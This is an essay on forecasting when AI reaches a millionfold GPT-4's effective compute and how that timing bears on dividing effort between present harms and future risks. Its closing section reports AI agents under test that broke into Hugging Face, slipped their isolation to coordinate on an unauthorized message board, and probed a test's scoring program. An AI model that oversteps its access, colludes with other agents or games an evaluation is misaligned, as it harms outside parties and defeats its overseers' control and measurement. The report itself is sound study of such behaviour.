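GPT-4 scores 125.8 on Epoch AI's capability index, and GPT-6 Astra, released three and a half years later, scores about 167. The largest training runs grew roughly 60-fold in that time, but some of the increase in score came from better algorithms, better data and new ways of using compute. If these keep improving, a laboratory could build the equivalent of a model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute years before anyone uses that much (2 × 10³¹ FLOP).

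### Where the 41 points came from

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. They collected 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the formula puts GPT-4 and a 2026 model on one scale even if no benchmark tested both. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so the method does not force the best score to rise steadily. The units are arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies that test AI models, Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet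 at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that, across models, the index rises about 15 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. At that rate, 60 times more compute explains 27 of the 41 points gained. Getting the other 14 from compute alone would take a further ninefold increase, so better methods would have made compute about nine times as productive since GPT-4, or 1.9 times a year.

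That slope is probably too steep for this purpose. Models trained with more compute also tend to be newer, so the slope of a line fitted to all of them includes some of the gains from newer methods. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, compute explains only 18 of the 41 points. Better methods would then have to explain the other 23, which is equivalent to a 200-fold increase in compute, or about 4.7-fold a year.

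OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher. On the scale Ho and Denain's team used, before Epoch converted it to the index, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the difference equals about a year of progress. Most of the gain probably came from reasoning.

### How researchers measure better methods

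Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from the Chinchilla formula and let each parameter and each token become more valuable as the years pass:

L = E + A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which researchers learn to use parameters and data better. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at a + b. The team fitted versions of this formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. A halving every eight months equals a 2.8-fold gain per year, which people usually round to three.

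A simpler method is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it, and measure how fast the lowest training compute among them falls over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, calls this "lines on a graph" and shows that it can be very inaccurate with few data points. For example, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, progress would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

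This method measures how little compute a laboratory needs to catch up with an existing model, which is easier than building a better one. A follower can train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. But distillation doesn't help a laboratory whose own model is already the best, because it has no teacher to copy. As expected, estimates of the rate of catching up are higher than the rate at the frontier. A 2025 estimate by Scher has a median of 16-fold a year.

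*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used METR's time horizons instead of loss or test scores and found a rate close to the one from 2024.

| Estimate | Based on | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Time horizons | 3.5× | 2–37× |
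| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up | 16× | 2–200× |
| Ho's own guess, 2026 | All of the evidence | 10× | 2–50× |

The first range comes from a later re-run with updated data, and Scher's range is around his overall guess of 20-fold. Ho says his own guess might change for trivial reasons.

The statistical estimates also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods on a given date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, because the laboratories with the most compute may also have the best methods. Ho concedes that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate in his 2024 paper and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

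### When effective compute reaches a million times GPT-4's

If raw compute grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. At that rate, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it would reach a million times GPT-4's level in mid-2028. The largest training runs have grown a little more slowly, and counting from their actual size in September 2026 moves the date to the end of 2028. From that same size, raw compute alone would take until about the start of 2033.

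The table repeats the second calculation for other rates of improvement. The last column shows what the capability index would be at a million times GPT-4's compute if the index keeps rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Methods improve | Orders of magnitude above GPT-4, September 2026 | A millionfold arrives | Index score at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
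| 2× a year | 2.8 | End of 2029 | 213 |
| 3× a year | 3.5 | End of 2028 | 197 |
| 6× a year | 4.5 | Autumn 2027 | 181 |
| 10× a year | 5.3 | Early 2027 | 173 |
| 20× a year | 6.3 | Already passed | 165 |

An earlier date in this table implies a less capable model. The index has risen 41 points since GPT-4 regardless of how fast methods improved, so if they improved faster, each tenfold increase in effective compute must have added fewer points. If methods improved 20-fold a year, a model with a million times GPT-4's effective compute would already exist and would be no better than Astra. If they improved twofold a year, such a model would be three years away and far more capable than anything available now.

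Effective compute can therefore help estimate when a milestone will be reached, but not what a model at that milestone will be able to do. Nobody can directly check whether algorithmic improvements are equivalent to the added raw compute either, because that would require training a model with GPT-4's methods on 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### Gains that depend on scale

The dates also assume that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor in a small run and a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that for the biggest improvement of the 2010s, the factor varied with the size of the run.

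Researchers took a small modern model, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. A 2024 estimate put the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000.

Most of the difference came from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Before 2017, language models were usually LSTMs, which process text one token at a time. The transformer, the design behind every GPT, processes many tokens at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, and the gap kept widening as the loss fell. Extrapolated to a large 2023 training run, the switch gives a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between parameters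 and data, as the Chinchilla team recommended, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these make a total gain of about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

GPT-4 was already a transformer, so the switch to transformers, the largest efficiency gain in the historical record, can't be counted again. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to improve in efficiency by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient throughout when compared with ordinary transformers. A threefold annual rate measured mostly on models older than GPT-4 is therefore weak support for a date in 2028, which depends on discoveries made after GPT-4.

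Their evidence is thin at large scales, where it matters most. The transformers they trained had at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figure extrapolates their results by several orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change that figure a lot. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with a theory based on scale.

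Better data can improve a model without more compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of the progress forecasters attribute to algorithms comes from cleaner and better-chosen text, increasingly written by other models. Patel and Han tested part of this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They trained models with every combination of seven published recipes and seven public collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newest recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

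Multiplying those gives 44, but switching to the newest recipe and text together gave a gain of only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach's team found the same kind of overlap, with separate gains that multiplied to 21.7 but a combined gain of 7.9. Totaling a laboratory's announced improvements will therefore probably overstate its overall gain.

Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for big models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Most of the datasets they used were also selected from a single web archive, and there is a limit to how many times people can improve on the same archive by filtering it. Training recipes may matter more than their test shows, because many were designed to keep very large runs from breaking down, which doesn't help in runs too small to have that problem.

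Some gains also hold only for certain tasks. One collection in the experiment, the Pile, includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, and it did worse than plain web text from 2019. The test consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of the Pile didn't help. A programming test might have ranked the collections differently. A laboratory that chooses data to suit popular benchmarks will seem to gain effective compute, but customers who use the model for other tasks may not notice any improvement.

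### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Raw training compute includes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that follows pretraining, although outsiders rarely know how many operations it took. Counts of training FLOP leave out the extra computation a model does while answering.

The first reasoning models used both. Ho and a colleague estimated that this change improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. At the rates above, that much progress would ordinarily take between one and three years, but laboratories made it in a few months.

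Laboratories may not be able to repeat their early gains from reinforcement learning with so little extra compute. Pretraining corrects a model at every token, while reinforcement learning may give one pass or fail after an attempt thousands of tokens long, so each operation teaches the model less. The early gains still took little extra compute because laboratories were doing so little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1% of a training budget, doing ten times as much raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the laboratory's chip supply.

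Good measurements of the returns are scarce. Toby Ord observed that equal gains in accuracy on OpenAI's o1 chart took equal multiples of compute, and this is still among the few measurements based on a leading laboratory's own data. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Some evidence suggests that better techniques make the returns to reinforcement learning steeper, so a curve measured with older techniques could be too pessimistic.

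More is known about how far extra computation per answer can replace training. Using a 2023 Epoch AI study, Cunningham's team estimate that ten times more training is worth 10 to 100 times more computation per answer. A run with a million times GPT-4's compute would be about 10,000 times larger than the largest runs of 2026. At the estimated rate, making up that difference with computation per answer would turn a $1 answer into one costing between $10,000 and $100 million. That might be worth paying for a few scientific problems, but the expense recurs with every answer, whereas training is paid for once. The estimate also predates today's reasoning models, and nobody has tested it across a 10,000-fold difference in training.

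In July 2026 METR published a test of how much progress longer effort brings on a real research problem. It gave AI agents a task on which programmers compete in public, training the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible. The agents found several improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People start more slowly and cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, but their returns diminish much less quickly. The test shows that an AI system can run out of good ideas long before it has spent its budget, but the agents' curve comes from a single run on a single problem, so it is weak evidence about research in general.

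### If growth in compute slows

So far the calculations have treated better methods as something that arrives by the calendar. Researchers discover them by running experiments, however, and experiments use chips. Whitfill and colleagues build this into a model with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. If a laboratory also splits its chips between training and experiments in a fixed ratio, growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in its total research compute.

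They estimate that ten times more effective compute makes time horizons 2.8 times longer. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold and horizons double every seven months, which was the trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, half the rate in orders of magnitude, this also slows algorithmic progress to about 1.9-fold, and horizons double only every 14 months.

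They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, which keep roughly to the old pace until about 2028 and then level off. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the old trend continued. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the levelling off.

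The team checked one prediction on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models. Within each family, the models differ mainly in size because they were trained with nearly the same methods. A single slope fitted all of them well over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. If the flattening is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. Halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%.

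Growth in time horizons has since sped up. Anthropic reports that they now double about every four months. At that pace, models will reach a one-month horizon in 2027, two years earlier than even the forecast without delays. Growth in training compute for the largest runs hasn't sped up as much. Perhaps laboratories expanded their experiments and reinforcement learning faster than the published figures show, in which case the theory could still hold. Otherwise, horizons depend less on compute than the theory assumes.

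The link between chips and algorithms strongly affects when effective compute would reach a million-fold increase. The next table starts from September 2026 and assumes that raw compute growth changes immediately. In the last column, algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as it would under Whitfill and colleagues' model.

| Raw compute grows | Algorithms improve 3× a year regardless | Algorithms slow with compute |
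| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5× a year | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
| 2.5× a year, like chip sales | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.4× a year, with flat spending | Autumn 2030 | Autumn 2036 |

If algorithms improve on their own, a collapse in investment costs only two years. If they depend on compute, it costs eight.

### AI systems as researchers

Whitfill and colleagues assume that chips for experiments are the only thing limiting research. This rules out by construction the case that worries many people, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that growth in compute hardly matters. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, ask what it would take. They call progress self-sustaining if it keeps speeding up without any growth in staff or chips, and their condition multiplies three numbers:

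return to research × research effort per index point × index points from better algorithms > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. The last number is 6.5, which is the slope of 15 points per order of magnitude converted to natural logarithms. The middle number must therefore exceed 1/6.5, which means that each extra point a model scores has to raise the laboratory's research productivity by more than about 15%.

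Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, well short of 15%, and the team think the staff are very likely exaggerating. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4% a point. Passing the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly 12-fold gain.

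The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is disputed. If they improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of threefold, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to 7%, which the fourfold gain would pass. But the index has risen only 41 points since GPT-4, so if algorithms improved that fast, each order of magnitude of effective compute must have added about 8 points instead of 15. Making both changes puts the threshold back at 14%. With the same correction, the threshold is between 13% and 25% for every rate from twofold to 20-fold a year. The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is therefore more robust than the uncertainty in its inputs suggests.

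The 9% figure is also an average over more than a year, during which AI's contribution was rising. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a project with those of its human researchers. The 2025 models did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by AI systems writing code had grown 100-fold in six months. If the latest point on the index was worth 15% or more, we couldn't tell from the 9% average.

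Even then, the acceleration could stop early. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute in a training run, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Cutting that one's compute to zero would double efficiency, and no further gain would be possible. If most gains also need scale, as Gundlach's team believe, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might discover excellent algorithms that they couldn't use. Cunningham and colleagues reply that laboratories may have found methods that need a lot of compute because they had compute to spare. Researchers who expected a fixed supply would look for methods that need less, as university groups already do.

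Data is another possible limit. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reports a hard search for a shortage that would stop an intelligence explosion, which found only ones that would slow it. Choosing better training text, which greatly improved Patel and Han's small models, looks like work that AI systems could do by trial and error.

In 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. Ho expects chips to be a strong constraint, but he still gives roughly a 15% chance that software alone will produce five orders of magnitude of progress in a single year. Combined with the compute of the largest training runs of 2026, that would exceed a million times GPT-4's effective compute without any new data centers.

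Such a jump might not carry over to most jobs. AI systems are best at research when a computer can check the result within hours, as with making training faster or raising a test score. Progress on that kind of research could speed up while progress on slower and vaguer work continued at its old pace. Effective compute, as measured by researchers' benchmarks, would then pass a million times GPT-4's even though Epoch AI's managers might still be sending back the reports.

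## How the timeline affects the weight given to near-term concerns

AI already causes some harms, such as biased screening of visa applicants, deepfake pornography and misinformation. Others might come from systems far more capable than today's. Governments, charities and researchers have to divide limited money and staff between the two, and the right division seems to depend on how soon those systems will arrive.

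### The argument from timelines

Suppose a regulator has ten staff. If a model trained with a million times GPT-4's compute is thirty years off and nobody knows what it could do, the staff will do more good by investigating biased software than by writing rules for that model. If it is three years off, writing the rules becomes a serious competitor. The argument has five premises:

1. The regulator can tell roughly whether such systems are years or decades away.
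2. Preparation loses value with time, because today's methods may not suit a system whose abilities are unknown.
3. If the systems are far off, the regulator can put off preparing without losing much.
4. Effort spent on distant risks comes out of the effort spent on present harms.
5. The gravest risks come only from models much larger than today's.

Deciding how much weight to give near-term concerns also requires judging how much harm the same amount of work could prevent in each case, which a forecast of dates can't show.

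### Years or decades

The equivalent of a training run with a million times GPT-4's compute could exist by the end of 2028 if we include gains from better algorithms. Estimates for raw compute alone range from 2032 to the mid-2040s.

Ord argues in his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* that nobody should plan around a single date. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years away to a hundred. Kokotajlo, who is known for early forecasts, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will exist by then and about a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

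People have also argued about dates when they disagreed about something else. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case had never assumed it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at the time.

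### Preparation that goes out of date

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how an uncertain arrival date affects the value of preparing now. Preparation loses 20% of its value each year as methods go out of date, so after t years it keeps 0.8^t of its original value. The system arrives in 2, 10 or 19 years, which roughly matches one of the dates given earlier for effective compute and two of those for raw compute.

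| Arrival | Probability | Value left | Probability × value | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years (end of 2028) | 30% | 64% | 0.192 | 80% |
| 10 years (2036) | 40% | 11% | 0.043 | 18% |
| 19 years (2045) | 30% | 1.4% | 0.004 | 2% |
| Total | 100% | – | 0.239 | 100% |

Four-fifths of the expected value comes from the earliest date, although the system probably won't arrive then. A planner who used only the median date, ten years away, would put the value of preparation at 0.107, less than half the correct figure.

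The chance of early arrival therefore matters more than the median. Moving the median from 10 years to 14 lowers the total by only 11%. Cutting the chance of arrival in two years from 30% to 10%, and dividing those 20 percentage points between the later dates, nearly halves the total without changing the median.

The same figures allow a rough comparison with work on present harms. On average, preparation done now keeps 24% of its original value by the time the system arrives. It is therefore the better choice only if, when fresh, a unit of it would prevent at least 4.2 times as much harm as a unit of work on present harms. That threshold would be 1.6 times if the system were certain to arrive in two years, and 69 times if it were certain to take 19 years.

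For many people, the choice between preparing for such a system and working on near-term concerns will not depend on when the system arrives. Someone who thinks preparation could prevent a thousand times as much harm, because it might save humanity, will prefer it even if the system is 19 years away, while someone who thinks nobody can usefully prepare for an unknown system will never prefer it. The timeline affects the choice only for people whose estimates of the value of preparation fall in between.

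The 20% rate is the weakest part of the model. At 5% a year, the earliest date would account for only 43% of the value. Ord points out that large language models and transformers did not exist nine years ago, so a safety method designed then for the leading systems would probably be of little use now. But *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggests that policy work may last longer than people assume, partly because regulators facing a new problem often adapt existing rules. A duty to report accidents, for example, could outlast several changes in how laboratories build models.

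### Fewer people can work on early risks

The model leaves out how many other people will work on the problem. If AI arrives in thirty years, thousands of researchers may have prepared for it, and one more hour of work in 2026 would add little. If it arrives in two years, only people working now can help.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth less in proportion to the total already expected:

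value of early-focused work / value of later-focused work = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

S stands for soon and L for later. For each case, p is its probability, n is the usefulness of today's work compared with work done just before arrival, and r is the total work done by the time of arrival. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, early arrival is less than a quarter as likely as late arrival, but work aimed at it is about three times as valuable.

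The result depends heavily on the last ratio, for which the five estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using 1.4 instead of 10 gives 0.46, which reverses the preference.

Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption about future effort, that work done today attracts more work later. When he counted only that effect, work focused on later scenarios was about one and a half times as valuable as work focused on early ones. He thought the truth lay between the two results and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of early scenarios. Both calculations concern how to divide effort within AI safety, not how much should go to present harms.

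### Work that takes a decade

The argument from timelines relies on the assumption that preparation can wait if the systems are far off. That assumption is wrong for a treaty but reasonable for a technical test of a particular kind of model, which a laboratory can design in months once the model exists.

Nuclear arms control shows how long that can take. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an early attempt at international control of atomic weapons, failed. In the 1950s and 1960s a group of technical and social scientists worked out why defences against missiles could be dangerous, persuaded American officials and built links with Soviet scientists. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972. Stix and Maas attribute much of the group's influence to its agreement on concrete goals. If the scientists had waited until missile defences were nearly ready, the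 group would not have existed in time to persuade anyone.

Suppose an AI treaty takes ten years to negotiate, and its members then keep it up to date. With the same three dates, the treaty has a 70% chance of being ready in time if negotiations start now. It would be too late if the AI arrives in two years, just in time if it arrives in ten, and well in time if it arrives in 19. The chance falls to 30% if negotiations start in five years, and to zero if they start in ten. With a smoother spread of dates, the chance would fall gradually, but still with every year of delay.

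Most of the value of quick technical preparation comes from cases where the AI arrives early. A slow treaty can't help in those cases, but work on it still has to start now so that it's ready if the AI arrives later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the general point that people can't always postpone such work without losing some of its value.

Ord applies this to books, which he thinks take about five years from planning to real influence. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little to guard against early arrival, while people who already specialize in AI risk may neglect projects that take five years or more. In an earlier essay for the Global Priorities Project, he recommended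 more work over the following decade on choosing directions and building up the field.

### Present harms first

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and many leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects several of the objections that quickly followed. The law professor Ryan Calo wanted attention on privacy, bias and environmental damage because these problems already exist. The computer scientist Mark Riedl worried that funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who studies AI and its regulation, suspected that the signatories wanted to weaken the European Union's coming AI law.

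A *Nature* editorial similarly told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a later article on how the public assesses risk, disagrees with the editorial.

Only some of these objections depend on when powerful AI will arrive. The clearest example is from 2015, when the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng said he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. That reason weakens if powerful AI is near. But an earlier arrival date would not remove Bryson's suspicion about the motives of the people giving the warning. The linguist Emily Bender has likewise called those people "not natural allies" of researchers who study present harms.

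AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decisions, takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say the organization also takes long-term risks seriously. They object to the extreme claims, both hopeful and fearful, that dominate the debate, because they think these lead to worse governance.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy even if models improve quickly, because companies and public bodies are slow to adopt new tools and reorganize around them. They recommend focusing on making institutions more resilient to many kinds of AI failure rather than on planning for a superintelligence. On their view, even a million-fold training run in 2032 would leave time to respond. The poor results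 on Epoch AI's office tasks fit this view, although models have improved quickly at tasks that companies can already check.

### Preparation first

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, argued in 2025 that the years to about 2030 matter most. Like Aschenbrenner, he thought companies could not keep multiplying their spending, and he expected growth in chips and research staff to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. If AI could not speed up its own development by then, he thought progress would probably slow and a breakthrough would be less likely in any later year. He considered this slowdown about as likely as AI speeding up its own development, though his estimate for either varied between 30% and 80% "depending on the day".

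This is a better argument for urgency than a single early date. It explains why the probability should be high in the next few years and then decline over a long period, the pattern that gives early cases so much weight in the illustration. But it is easy to apply too widely, because Todd cared most about AI that can contribute to AI research, and a laboratory could build that long before anyone trains a model with 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The limits may also arrive later than he expected if data-center builders keep to their published plans.

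His argument also supports some slow work, such as negotiating treaties and starting new research fields. If nobody reaches the threshold by 2032, the wait could last decades, and work begun in the 2020s would have time to mature.

### The view that the division is a mistake

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, reject the choice between a near-term camp and a long-term camp. They argue that policies and research directions chosen now could affect long-term outcomes, and that people who work on present harms could use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning.

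Prunkl and Whittlestone think the terms "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are and how extreme. A present-day system can have effects that last for generations, for example if it entrenches inequality or changes what people expect of privacy. A regulator who investigates biased software may therefore be doing long-term work. This weakens any comparison, including the one above, that counts present harm as a single loss and future harm as much larger.

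Stix and Maas propose that the camps cooperate without settling their argument, through what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement." The parties agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it, as governments did with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This approach suits cases where the underlying disagreement won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction could both support independent audits of AI systems. Stix and Maas also fear that lawmakers who see experts arguing will treat them as rival interest groups, and that the chance to shape new rules will pass.

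Sætra and Danaher suggest applying ordinary risk management to AI. A chemical company plans for spills this year and also for the possibility that its whole business will become unviable, without having to choose between the two. Similarly, an organization can place each AI risk on a grid of likelihood and impact, then respond in proportion. Bias would be rated very likely with a moderate impact, and human extinction unlikely with an enormous impact.

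The grid requires a likelihood, which nobody can estimate well for systems at an untested scale. Sætra and Danaher also accept that some critics will refuse to use the grid because they see the choice of which risks to discuss as political. Even with cooperation, if eight of the regulator's ten staff work on audits that both sides want, someone still has to decide what the other two will do.

### Whether distant risks displace present ones

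Many critics believe that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and finds some of them weak. In one version, talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype, which then distract people from present harms. But ChatGPT's release could have caused both the investment and the worry. Even if the talk did increase investment, more money for AI doesn't necessarily mean less attention to its harms. The paper accepts that technology executives can distract from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

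The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. All participants then rated various outcomes.

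The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted p-value estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce an effect at least this large, after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

| Rating | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
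| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it, but mostly did not reduce their worry about other harms. The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. If the fall were real, it would support the critics, because it would mean that people still expected present harms but thought they mattered less. But it was probably due to chance, since the third experiment had more participants and found a small, statistically insignificant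 change in the other direction. In every group of the third experiment, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make readers worry less about other things. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage, and it doesn't test what happens inside institutions. A foundation has to divide its money between concerns, while a reader can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle how these narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

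The public may pay less attention to distant risks than to near-term ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that warnings about extinction had not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. Campaigners for rules on very large models might therefore do better to talk about present harms, which is the reverse of what the critics fear.

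### Whether grave risks wait for larger models

There are two reasons to doubt that the gravest risks come only from models far larger than today's. If they did, the date of a million-fold training run would mark when those risks begin.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present social and political harms can indirectly make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. For example, misinformation involving AI that isn't very capable could weaken a government's ability to respond to a pandemic. The paper describes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate how likely they are, so it shows only that the risk is possible.

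The other is that existing systems have already done things people once expected only from much more advanced ones. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI worked out on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible.

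METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was measuring. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR found that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

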